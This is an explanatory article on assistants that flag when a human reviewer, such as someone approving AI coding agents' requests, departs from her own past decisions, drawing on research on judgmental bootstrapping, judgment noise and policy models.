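# AI assistants that flag departures from an overseer's own past judgments

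## What does such an assistant do?

An assistant that flags departures from a reviewer's own past judgments is a decision aid for people who judge many similar cases. It uses a model fitted to one person's past decisions to predict how that person will decide each new case, then compares the prediction with the actual decision. It shows a notice only when the two differ, and uses it to ask the person to look again without proposing an answer.

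Judges, insurance underwriters, fingerprint analysts and people who review AI systems' actions in advance all do this kind of work. An invented example from AI oversight illustrates the parts.

Suppose a software company runs AI coding agents, which write and change code by themselves but must ask before certain actions, such as deleting files or using a password. A reviewer rules on 200 of these requests in an eight-hour day, so she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She allows the request or escalates it to the security team, and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. She is an overseer because she judges the work of AI systems. After fifty working days, the log holds 10,000 of her decisions.

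By then she has habits, and she probably couldn't write most of them down. She escalates nearly everything that touches customer data. She is relaxed about test servers, except on Fridays, because nobody will be around at the weekend to undo a mistake. Her decision policy is the regular way she turns the features of a case into a decision. A policy model is a statistical or language model that the company fits to her log to predict her next decision. In an older technique, judgmental bootstrapping, such a model takes over the decisions, but here she still makes them and the model only provides a check.

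### One flag

At 4:40 on a Thursday afternoon, a reviewer gets request number 171, a request from an agent to run a clean-up script on a test server. The reviewer reads the first few lines of the script, allows it and enters a risk score of 2.

The assistant acts only now. From her log, the policy model predicts a 94% probability that she would escalate this request, and a score of about 7. Her decision differs enough from this prediction that the assistant shows a flag, which is a notice that a decision does not fit the reviewer's past decisions. The flag shows no score or verdict. Beneath it, the assistant lists four requests from the past two months, all of which she escalated and scored between 6 and 8. Each was for a script on a test server and used a password that also opened the customer database.

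The reviewer opens the request again and finds the same password on line 40, which she had missed. She changes "allow" to "escalate", raises the score to 7 and goes on to request 172. Her first answer was a lapse, meaning a decision the reviewer would take back on a second look at the same facts.

The security team might instead have replaced the shared password that morning, and she might have read the email about it while the policy model had no record of it. Then 2 was a sensible score and she keeps it. Or she might have come to think, over the last month, that she used to be too strict about test servers. That would be drift, a lasting change in a reviewer's standard, and the flag would be based on a standard she has given up. All three situations look the same on the screen, and she has to work out which one she is in.

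Whoever builds the assistant must also decide how to handle drift in the overseer's judgments. A policy model that keeps learning from her newest decisions changes as her judgments change, and after a while it stops raising flags about test servers. A frozen model, fitted to an early period and never updated, keeps comparing her decisions with the ones she made then.

### Flag or recommendation?

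Had the company bought a more ordinary tool, request 171 would have arrived with "Escalate, risk 7" printed at the top. That is a recommendation, an answer that an AI system proposes for the reviewer to accept or reject. It makes a claim about the request. A flag makes a claim about the reviewer: she doesn't usually do this. It also arrives after she has committed herself, so the model's 7 cannot have pulled her own first score upward. (That pull, of a value seen beforehand on the judgment that follows, is anchoring.)

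The difference is smaller than it sounds, though. With only two options, she can infer from a flag on "allow" that the model predicted "escalate". A flag on a risk score of 2 is less clear, since the model might have predicted a 5 or a 9, but she can roughly infer the prediction from four old cases with scores of 6 to 8. So "proposes no answer" describes a flag's wording better than the information it contains. The flag still differs in the order of events and in that its implied answer comes from her own record.

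### Consistency and accuracy

The assistant checks whether a reviewer's decision is consistent with how that reviewer handles similar cases. It is easy to mistake this for checking accuracy, which is whether the decision is right.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the error. Say a request deserves a 7, and two reviewers each score it five times over several months without recognising it. Reviewer A gives 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. Reviewer B gives 5, 9, 7, 8 and 6. A's scores are very steady but average 2.8 points too low, which is bias. B's scores average exactly 7, so B has no bias, but they vary a lot, which is noise. The usual measure of total error, the mean of the squared errors, is 8 for A and 2 for B. Although A's total error is four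 times B's, an assistant that compared each reviewer with their own past scores would hardly ever flag A.

B's problem is occasion noise, the variation in one reviewer's judgments from one time to another. UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) describes a fingerprint analyst who, seeing only the print, calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. If the analyst had changed the verdict after hearing about ballistics evidence, Kahneman would count that as bias.

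The company can measure occasion noise by slipping old requests back into the queue. A repeat case is a past case that the reviewer sees again without notice, and self-agreement is the rate at which she gives repeat cases the same answer as before. Suppose she gets 50 repeat cases and matches her earlier ruling on 44, a self-agreement of 88%. Jason Collins, in online notes on noise, points out that two inconsistent decisions can't both be right, so the company can detect mistakes without knowing the correct answers. The six mismatched pairs must contain at least six mistakes among the 100 rulings, provided the right answers haven't changed. This is only a minimum, because she could have been wrong both times on any of the 44 matching pairs. A reviewer who allowed every request would have a self-agreement of 100%.

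Something similar happens when AI models grade work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude-Opus-5.5. GPT-6-Astra agreed with itself perfectly on some later grading steps, in part because it let no submission past the first two gates, which made every later verdict a "no". *Into the Unknown* therefore also checked the grades against experts' criticisms. Claude-Opus-5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6-Astra on the individual items of the grading scheme but less consistent on the overall decision, because one decisive item can flip it. The coding reviewer has the same problem whenever a single detail, such as a password, settles whether she escalates.

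### What to compare a decision with

Why can't a comparison with the reviewer's own past find bias? Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats a judgment as a sum of three parts. The paper works in log-odds, a rescaling of probability, but the idea carries over to the risk score:

score = true risk + bias + occasion noise

The bias is whatever this reviewer adds to every request of a given kind, and the noise is new each time. (Usage varies here. Kahneman and his co-authors count a lasting quirk of one judge as noise if other judges don't share it, because from the point of view of the organisation it is scatter. For an aid that follows one person, Arbuzov's usage is handier: whatever stays with the reviewer is bias.)

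If she scores the same request twice, both scores include the true risk and her bias, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between two draws of noise. Nobody has to know the true risk to make this comparison, but it cannot show her bias. A policy model fitted to thousands of her decisions allows roughly the same comparison. It predicts the true risk plus her bias, as far as they can be inferred from the recorded features, so the gap between her score and the prediction is noise plus the effect of anything the model has no record of, like the email about the password.

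Comparing a reviewer's judgments with a colleague's, rather than with her own past ones, also reveals differences between their biases. The true risk and any bias they share still cancel out. Organisations make such comparisons in a noise audit, where many people judge the same case independently. At one investment firm, two analysts valuing the same company differed by 44 percent on average, according to Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony in the McKinsey Quarterly interview. Colleagues who trained together are less useful for finding bias. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. When one reviewer consults herself, the correlation is 1, and the same formula gives exactly one independent evaluator however many times she looks.

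Comparing decisions with a written rule reveals departures from the rule, whether the reviewer or the rule is at fault. The true outcome is the best reference point because it exposes both bias and noise, but it is often unavailable. For example, if the security team blocks a request that the reviewer escalated, nobody finds out what the script would have done.

An aid can also make its comparison before the reviewer commits to an answer or afterwards. In the running example the eight combinations look like this:

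| Compared with | Before she commits | After she commits |
|---|---|---|
| Her own past | "You usually escalate these" appears with the request | A flag appears if her ruling doesn't fit her log |
| Colleagues | The request arrives with three colleagues' scores | Her score goes into a comparison with theirs |
| A written rule | A checklist comes with the request | Software checks her ruling against the rule |
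| The true outcome | A model trained on past incidents recommends an answer | She learns a week later whether the script did damage |

Timing matters because people's judgments shift toward what they hear first. Sibony gives the example of a meeting where the boss forecasts inflation before anyone else speaks, and the others gradually converge on that forecast. An aid in the "before" column could influence the overseer in the same way.

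However, a recommendation doesn't become a flag just because it comes after the person's own judgment. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made their own prediction first, and an algorithm then offered advice only when it was likely to be more accurate than they were. The advice was still an answer, and it came from a model of the outcome.

Other aids have people review their own past decisions without using a policy model. In *(De)Noise* (2024), an experiment on inconsistency between decision-makers, participants reviewed their past decisions one by one, one by one with machine advice, or in pairs. Machine advice and meaningfully chosen pairs both had a large effect on people's decisions compared with one-by-one review without advice. This evidence is only indirectly relevant because the experiment targeted disagreement between people. It still relates to the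 four old requests under the flag, which let the reviewer compare cases instead of scoring one in isolation.

An assistant can also check a judgment against something the overseer wrote in the same sitting. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a very small study, an AI system compared scientific reviewers' ratings with their written critiques and found that some didn't match. Such a tool needs no record of earlier reviews, but it can't detect when a reviewer gives different but well-argued verdicts in March and in June.

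### Where the proposal comes from

Babic, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Better Way to Onboard AI*, advised companies to introduce AI much as they would train a new employee, starting with simple tasks. Their Harvard Business Review article sets out four phases. In INSEAD's condensed online version, the AI begins as an assistant that sorts data and can also suggest the choice an employee is most likely to make, based on their past choices. In the second phase, it becomes a monitor that forecasts the user's decision and flags the discrepancy if the user is about to choose something inconsistent with their past choices. They expect this to help most in high-volume work, when people get tired or distracted. In the third phase, the AI is a coach that might send a monthly summary of someone's decision patterns, such as a tendency to overconfidence. In the fourth, it is a teammate in a network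 where people and machines both contribute expertise. Babic, Chen and colleagues knew of no organisation that had reached this phase.

The assistant and the monitor can use the same prediction, but the assistant shows it before the person decides, while the monitor withholds it until they have decided. The article presents the monitor as the more advanced role for AI, but the monitor may well interfere less with the person's first judgment.

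The paper also recommends that companies set rules on when an employee should follow the AI's instruction and when to refer it to a superior. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, because a flag under such rules carries more force than most recommendations.

*Incremental AI* (Chen, 2023) adapts the scheme to judges. Stage 1 is a support tool that speeds up work, for instance by prefilling forms. Stage 2 is the "choice monitor", which points out inconsistencies and reminds the judge of her prior choices in similar situations. Stage 3 coaches her with feedback on outcomes, and stage 4 adds other people's decision histories. Chen contrasts these stages with the current approach, in which the AI recommends an optimal decision.

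The case against recommendations rests largely on one finding, that disparities between defendants grew when Kentucky judges received algorithmic risk scores for bail decisions. A case study from DIME, the World Bank's impact-evaluation group, attributes this finding to a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright. The algorithm's decisions would have reduced the disparities, but judges paid attention to it selectively. Chen's remedy is to appeal to motives that judges already have, such as the wish to see themselves as good and consistent decision-makers. This remedy is plausible, but the Kentucky result doesn't show that it would work. A judge who heeds risk scores selectively could also heed flags selectively, and revise only the rulings she was already uneasy about.

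Both texts propose an assistant without reporting a trial of one. DIME says its team "is developing" the stage 2 tool, a platform that would use a judge's written decisions to estimate how that judge would decide a similar case. The same case study includes a randomised trial in Chile, but that trial belongs to stage 3 and gave court managers information about their courts' performance. The case study is also unclear about what a choice monitor is for. In one place the monitor highlights inconsistencies, and in another it "predicts errors". A model of the judge's own habits can predict errors only if they are departures from those habits.

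In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to receive a custom generative AI assistant with training tailored to it, the assistant with generic training, or generic training alone. Judges given the tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The assistant was a general-purpose helper for trial courts, so the experiment did not test whether judges would welcome software that points out their own inconsistencies.

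## Why would a model of a reviewer know better than the reviewer?

The company fits its policy model only to the reviewer's decisions. Nobody labels those decisions as right or wrong, so the model contains no information about dangerous scripts that she didn't supply. Yet a flag is worth her time only if the model's prediction is sometimes better than her decision.

The usual answer is that the model copies the reviewer's habits but not her inconsistency. She may score a request differently because she is tired, or because the last ten requests were alarming and this one looks tame by comparison. These influences have little to do with the request itself and raise her scores about as often as they lower them, so they mostly cancel out when a statistician fits one rule to thousands of her decisions. The rule then works the same way at any time of day.

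From the 1960s onward, management scientists and psychologists tested the most radical form of this idea, judgmental bootstrapping, in which the model replaces the judge. (Statisticians also use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling method.) None of these studies showed people flags, so they are only indirect evidence about the assistant.

### Managers, clinicians and an admissions committee

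Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied rules for deciding how much a factory should produce and how many people it should employ. Such a rule can be derived from a model of costs, but Bowman took the coefficients from managers' own past decisions and tried this on half a dozen cases. Bowman's theory was that a manager decides well on average but varies a lot around that average. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested the theory at an electronics firm. When the manager had little information about future sales, a plan based on average past behaviour did considerably better than the manager's own first plan. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, counts three studies in which this approach, known as bootstrapping, improved companies' production decisions.

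Clinical diagnosis allows a stricter test, because the researcher can know the right answers and keep them out of the model. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 861 psychiatric patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields eleven scores per patient. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient from least to most psychotic, using only those scores. The patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic, were the right answers.

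For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. Applying those weights to every patient gave a second, perfectly consistent set of ratings. Goldberg then correlated both sets with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they were based on.

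A model can look good because it learned from the same cases it is tested on, so Goldberg also built models on part of the profiles and tested them on the rest. Models built on only a tenth of the profiles, about 86 cases, still won 72% of the comparisons. The reviewer of coding agents reviews 86 requests in less than half a day, though her requests have more than eleven relevant features.

Other methods did better than modelling one psychologist. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. Weights fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. A company that can get several opinions, or find out what actually happened, has better options than holding one person to her own habits.

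In 1971, Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, studied his own department's admissions committee. He compared its ratings of applicants with the ratings faculty gave the same students after two to five years in the programme. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, while a model of the committee reached 0.25. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the study as covering one committee and 111 decisions. This is thin evidence, and it covers only applicants who were admitted.

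### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964 shows where the gain comes from. It belongs to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person judges something hidden through visible features, as if through a lens. A researcher fits two linear formulas to the same features. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the reviewer's scores. Then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

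- **r** is the reviewer's accuracy, the correlation between her scores and the truth.
- **Re** is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth (e stands for environment).
- **Rs** is how well a linear formula predicts the reviewer's scores (s stands for subject). Researchers usually call it consistency.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she weighs the features roughly as she should.
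- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if her departures from her own formula tend to go in the same direction as the truth's departures from the best formula.

If we replace the reviewer with her model, Rs becomes 1, because the model follows her formula exactly. The first term grows to G·Re, and the second disappears because √(1−1²) is zero.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The reviewer's first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and her second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.043, so her accuracy is about 0.55. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even though it uses the same features and weighs them exactly as she does. Removing her inconsistency adds 0.126 and discarding whatever she knew beyond the formula subtracts 0.043, which leaves the model ahead by 0.083. If C were 0.3, she would be about as accurate as the model.

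Goldberg's psychologists came closer to matching their models than the headline result suggests. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. By these figures, the model gained about 0.072 from consistency and lost about 0.046 by discarding some of the psychologist's knowledge, for a net gain of just under 0.03. The profiles came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 profiles the psychologists clearly beat their models, 0.20 to 0.13. That group also had the highest C of the seven, 0.19.

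The equation uses a correlation, so it ignores constant errors, which matter for an assistant. Scoring every request three points too low doesn't change a reviewer's r. The only bias that lowers r here is a misplaced weight, which shows up in G.

Rs is also a rougher measure of consistency than its usual name implies, and Goldberg's term for it, "linear predictability", is more accurate. The overseer in the running example is relaxed about test servers except on Fridays. A formula with one weight for test servers and another for Fridays can't express that exception, so part of her Friday strictness counts as random scatter, even though she applies it every week. A modern policy model can learn such exceptions, so what it leaves unexplained should contain less of her policy.

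### How large is the gain?

In their working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The averages were close to those in the worked example, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80 and C at 0.05. People's average accuracy was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation and note that only a test on new cases can establish it, so the 0.64 may overstate their accuracy.

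The advantage shrank with expertise, from 0.11 for novices to 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. On the raw averages, experts were barely more consistent than novices (0.83 against 0.79). They differed more in C, which was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, meaning that experts more often had a good reason when they departed from the formula.

Kaufmann and Wittmann kept only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies that trained people with feedback, leaving 35 studies and 52 tasks. The model did better in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain was 0.07. The gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, but the margins of error overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann see no clear evidence that expertise matters. Models did not improve on some experts. The gain was zero in four tasks of forecasting temperature and rainfall, and three pathologists who read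 real biopsy slides did marginally better than their models.

On a subset of the studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, and the gain rose to 0.23. This is an estimate of the gain under perfect measurement. An organisation that replaced its reviewers with models of them would probably see a gain nearer 0.07.

Earlier reviews found similar results. Kaufmann and Wittmann cite a 1981 review by Colin Camerer, which concluded that linear bootstrapping works well across many kinds of task, though they object that the review included laboratory tasks. They also cite a tally by Armstrong in which the model was more accurate than people in eight tasks, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

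Models of people tend to outperform the people they model. But a company would mostly buy an assistant for experienced reviewers, and for them the average gain is about 0.01 to 0.03, which is too small to justify telling an expert that her model is more accurate than she is. Flags make sense only if the expert and her model make mistakes on different requests, because then the requests they disagree on are worth checking again.

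### Do the reviewer's own weights matter?

In 1971 Dawes explained bootstrapping much as this section's opening paragraphs do: the model extracts the valid principles that a judge follows poorly. A year later he quoted the explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether the expert contributed anything to the model at all, and had an assistant build models with random weights. The only restriction was that every weight had to point in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, could never count against an applicant. For each data set they built 10,000 such models. These are the average correlations with the truth:

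| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
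| Point values of drawn ellipses (laboratory) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dawes wrote that random weights did better on average than the models of people. In his figures, they did better in three of the five tasks and worse in the other two, psychosis and ellipse. Equal weights beat the models of people in all five tasks. In two of the data sets, they also beat weights fitted to the truth. Dawes attributed this to having too few cases to estimate the fitted weights reliably.

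The weights matter so little because, in tasks like these, each feature pushes the answer in one direction whatever the others are, and a simple sum captures most of that effect. Dawes gives an example with four unrelated features. The correct formula gives the first and third twice as much weight as the others, but someone mistakenly doubles the second and fourth instead. Both formulas have the signs right, and their outputs still correlate at 0.80. The correlation is higher if the features tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do.

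Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the random-weights result in 1974, and Yu and Kuncel (2020) extended it in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*. They used three sets of records, covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate's ratings on the seven qualities, and compared the resulting scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Over 10,000 repetitions, the randomly weighted scores predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the psychologists' overall ratings did 77% of the time in one set and every time in the other two.

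They also ran a version that drew new random weights for each candidate. The average correlation fell by about half, from 0.18 to 0.09 in the first set and from 0.34 to 0.16 in the second. The weights were just as arbitrary in both versions, so inconsistency alone explains the drop. This is the clearest evidence that consistency has value of its own. But the drop overstates what a reviewer could gain from comparison with her own past judgments, because part of the inconsistency is disagreement between colleagues. Each set pools the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, who assessed only about nine to fourteen candidates each.

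If the company only wanted accurate scores, it might do as well to ignore the reviewer's log and add up the warning signs. It needs her own weights because a flag is a claim about her. But holding people to their own standard can help very little, as the Oregon committee shows. Following its own policy perfectly would have taken the committee from 0.19 to 0.25, while equal weights reached 0.48. Most of the shortfall came from the policy itself, which a flag based on that policy would not have corrected.

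This insensitivity to weights helps anyone building a policy model, because a rough estimate of the reviewer's weights predicts her scores nearly as well, on average, as an exact one. But a flag concerns a single request, and two formulas whose outputs correlate at 0.80 typically differ by 0.63 standard deviations on any one case. If her risk scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is about 1.6 points, enough to cause a false flag or hide a real lapse. Individual weights therefore matter more for flags than for bootstrapping.

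Dawes also concluded that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data too easily. A model can predict the reviewer's decisions well even if its weights differ from hers. An assistant that explained a flag by saying how much weight she usually gives to passwords could therefore be wrong about her. Citing the four old requests, as in the running example, avoids this problem because she did make those decisions.

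### The broken leg

Bootstrapping discards the whole difference between the reviewer's score and the model's prediction, including any part due to information that she had and the model lacked. The standard example is the broken leg, which Yu and Kuncel credit to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula may give a man a high probability of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The email about the replaced password gave the overseer this kind of information.

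People also think they have found a decisive exception, or "broken leg", when they haven't. Yu and Kuncel point out that decisive facts are rare by definition, so a judge has many more chances to make an ordinary mistake than to use a real insight. Such facts also make good stories, so people are tempted to apply them too widely and neglect duller information. The psychologists in their data may well have had résumés and personal impressions that the formulas lacked, but they still did worse than the formulas. On this evidence, a reviewer who dismisses a flag because "this one is different" will often be wrong.

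But these are averages over every departure, large or small, and nobody asked the psychologists to reconsider any of them. A second look might separate the good reasons from the bad ones. In the worked example, the reviewer's accuracy stays at 0.55 if she ignores her model and rises to 0.63 if she always adopts its prediction. If a tenth of the variance her formula leaves unexplained is knowledge and the rest is noise, she could reach about 0.67 by removing all the noise and keeping all the knowledge.

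A real assistant would improve the reviewer's accuracy much less than fully replacing her with the model would, because it can't interrupt her over every small discrepancy. Suppose it flags the 5% of decisions furthest from the model's prediction. If her departures follow a bell curve, those decisions contain a little over a quarter of the unexplained variance. Deferring to the model on all of them would raise her accuracy from 0.55 to about 0.56, roughly a fifth of the gain from full replacement. Flagging would help more if most of the damage came from a few large lapses, like missing a password on line 40, and her other departures were small. The bootstrapping studies report correlations across all cases, and we can't tell from those which pattern is typical.

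The bootstrapping results also don't show whether people can do the sorting, because bootstrapping replaces the person with a model. Yu and Kuncel suggest that showing judges their own fitted weights could make them more consistent, but didn't test this. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that gave people feedback on their own policy.

What the company records partly determines how hard the sorting is. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C was 0.03 when experimenters gave people the values of the features, and 0.13 when people had to find or work out the features themselves. The coding reviewer has to find them herself, by opening scripts and reading her email. If the security team logged password changes where the policy model could use them, the model could lower its prediction for the clean-up script by itself, and a flag that still appeared would be more likely to mean a lapse.

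## How does the assistant learn a reviewer's policy?

A policy model can learn only from what the company has recorded. The coding reviewer's log holds 10,000 decisions, which is plenty, but it also matters when she made them and what else the log contains.

### Building the log

The company should fit the model to decisions the reviewer made before she saw any aid. Once the assistant is running, she changes some of her answers after a flag. A model fitted to these final answers would partly learn from the previous model's predictions and make her look more consistent than she is. For request 171, the log should therefore keep both the 2 she entered first and the 7 she settled on. The company can then fit the next model to the first score and use the second to help count lapses.

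Someone else's screening can contaminate a log in the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models bail rulings by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In many cases, pretrial staff had already found the defendant eligible for release, and the magistrate agreed on paper without a hearing. The researchers dropped these cases because the outcomes partly reflected the staff's judgment. This reduced the dataset from 64,803 cases to 30,159.

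The log should also include a copy of what the reviewer saw when she decided, such as the script and any note the agent attached. A link isn't enough, because someone may edit the script later. The model must not use anything that happened after the decision. For example, if the log shows that the security team blocked a request the next day, a model that uses this fact will predict her escalations very well in testing but fail on new requests, where that information isn't available yet.

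Next, the designer has to choose the model's features. Some are obvious, like whether the script accesses customer data, but the hour of the day is a harder choice. If the reviewer gets more lenient after four o'clock, a model that includes the hour will learn this and predict "allow" for a late request. A careless approval at 4:40 will then match the prediction, and the assistant won't flag it. If the designer leaves the hour out, the model will treat her late leniency as unexplained variation, and the assistant can catch it. But the day of the week should stay in, because she has a reason for being stricter on Fridays. The data can't show which influences she would defend, so the designer has to ask her.

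Finally, the company fits the model and tests it on later cases. It might use the first forty working days (8,000 decisions) for fitting and the last ten (2,000) for testing. A random split is easier to pass. Coding agents often send batches of nearly identical requests, and a random split can put one of them in the fitting data and its twin in the test. It also mixes early and late decisions, which hides any change in her standard. (How often to refit the model as her standard changes is part of the problem of drift.)

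### What counts as a departure?

The assistant flagged request 171 by comparing the decision with a rule fitted to the reviewer's whole log. If that rule can't represent her Friday exception, the assistant will count some of her ordinary Friday rulings as departures.

The assistant can also look up the most similar past requests and check what she did with them. If she escalated 18 of the 20 most similar, allowing this one is a departure. This method doesn't require assuming a formula, and the assistant can show her the old cases directly. However, the results depend on how "similar" is defined. If the log doesn't record which systems a password opens, the past requests that appear most similar to request 171 are harmless clean-up scripts, and her mistake looks normal. Unusual requests are also a problem because even the most similar past requests may be very different from them.

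A departure can also be a contradiction in logic. Suppose the reviewer judges request A riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A. At least one of these judgments must be wrong, whatever her habits are. In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised a measure of how badly a set of comparisons contradict each other. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, use it to check a language model's comparisons. The judge says how many times greater one item is than another, for every pair of n items, and the answers go into a table. Then

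consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that equals n if all the ratios fit together and exceeds n if they don't. With three items, λ is 1 + x + 1/x, where x is the cube root of the direct ratio of A to C divided by the ratio implied by going through B.

Suppose she finds A twice as risky as B and B twice as risky as C, which implies that A is four times as risky as C. If she says four when comparing A with C directly, x is 1, λ is 3 and the index is 0. If she says two, x is about 0.79 and the index is 0.03. If she says that C is twice as risky as A, her judgments form a cycle. The direct ratio is then ½, x is ½, λ is 3.5 and the index is 0.25. Saaty then divided the index by its average for random tables of the same size, about 0.58 for three items, and treated results above roughly 0.1 as too inconsistent. Answering two gives 0.05 and the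 cycle gives 0.43. Yang and colleagues point out that comparisons can score as inconsistent even when their order is fine, as happens when she answers two.

Yang and colleagues used a language model's comparisons to weight grading criteria. When the comparisons scored badly for consistency, they had the model redo them all with its earlier judgments and reasons in view, and kept the new set only if it was more consistent. With this step, the resulting grades agreed with human preferences 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points more often on five of six benchmarks, and equally often on the sixth. So removing contradictions can bring judgments a little closer to the truth, at least for a language model.

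The coding reviewer's risk scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. To find one, the company would have to ask her to compare requests in pairs. Ten requests make 45 pairs, which is too many for daily use but possible as an occasional check. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such comparisons to check an annotator's consistency, since the standard method of showing the same items again takes time and money. A simpler check uses her ordinary log. If she escalated one request and allowed another that had all the same warning signs plus one more, the rulings conflict unless the requests differ in some way the log doesn't show.

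### How accurate can the model be?

Suppose the policy model matches 80% of the reviewer's later decisions. To know whether that is good, the company needs to know how often she would make the same decisions if she judged those cases again.

The assistant can test how consistent a reviewer is by showing her some cases again, after enough time has passed that she doesn't recognise them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses, then saw some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings on a five-point scale moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question.

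The coding reviewer matched her earlier ruling on 44 of 50 repeat cases. With so few cases, her true self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. If several hundred more cases put it at 85%, the highest share of her decisions that a model could match would be between 85% and 92%, depending on where her inconsistency comes from.

At one extreme, the reviewer always gives the same answer to 70% of requests and is equally likely to give either answer to the other 30%. On repeat cases she matches herself on all of the first group and half of the second, or 85% overall. The best possible model also predicts her answer 85% of the time, because it can only guess on the second group. At the other extreme, she has a usual answer to every request and gives it 91.8% of the time. She matches herself when she gives the usual answer twice or the unusual one twice, which also happens 85%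 of the time (0.918² + 0.082²). But a model that always predicts her usual answer is right 91.8% of the time.

A model at 80% is therefore 5 to 12 points below its ceiling, and the company shouldn't expect much from a better algorithm. Flags could be very useful if her inconsistency comes from occasional slips on requests where she has a usual answer, but not if it comes from toss-ups, where she has no settled view to be reminded of. Showing her some requests three or four times would help to tell these situations apart.

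Risk scores have a similar ceiling, the square root of the correlation between her first and second scores. If that correlation is 0.64, a perfect model of her could reach a correlation of 0.80 with her scores. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses this formula for people's ratings of how safe places look in images, though the noise in those ratings includes disagreement between people. The ceiling was 0.74 and the model's correlation with the ratings was 0.26, so noisy ratings explained only part of its poor result.

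The company also needs a baseline for the model's accuracy. If the reviewer allows 78% of requests, a program that always predicts "allow" matches 78% of her decisions, so a model that matches 80% has learned almost nothing about how she decides.

### Small models and the Texas magistrates

A linear model is the simplest choice. It needs little data, as Goldberg's psychologists showed, but it can't represent an exception unless the designer adds it by hand. A small decision tree can represent exceptions through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the script touches customer data, whether it runs on a test server and whether today is Friday. Each path through the tree ends in a prediction. The reviewer can read the whole tree and say whether it matches how she decides.

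The Harris County study is a large test of such trees. After a bail hearing, a magistrate decides whether the defendant can have a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must put up money to get out. Manchanda and colleagues had 22,361 usable cases from 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond in 82.5% of them. Most of the features covered criminal history, and the others included age and the type of charge.

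Very different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so the researchers listed every tree at most five questions deep that scored within 1% of the best for each magistrate, rather than picking one. Some magistrates had more than a thousand such trees and one had only seven. For one magistrate, some trees used the defendant's age and others used a medical condition instead. Quoting one tree to explain a flag is therefore as risky as quoting a linear model's weights.

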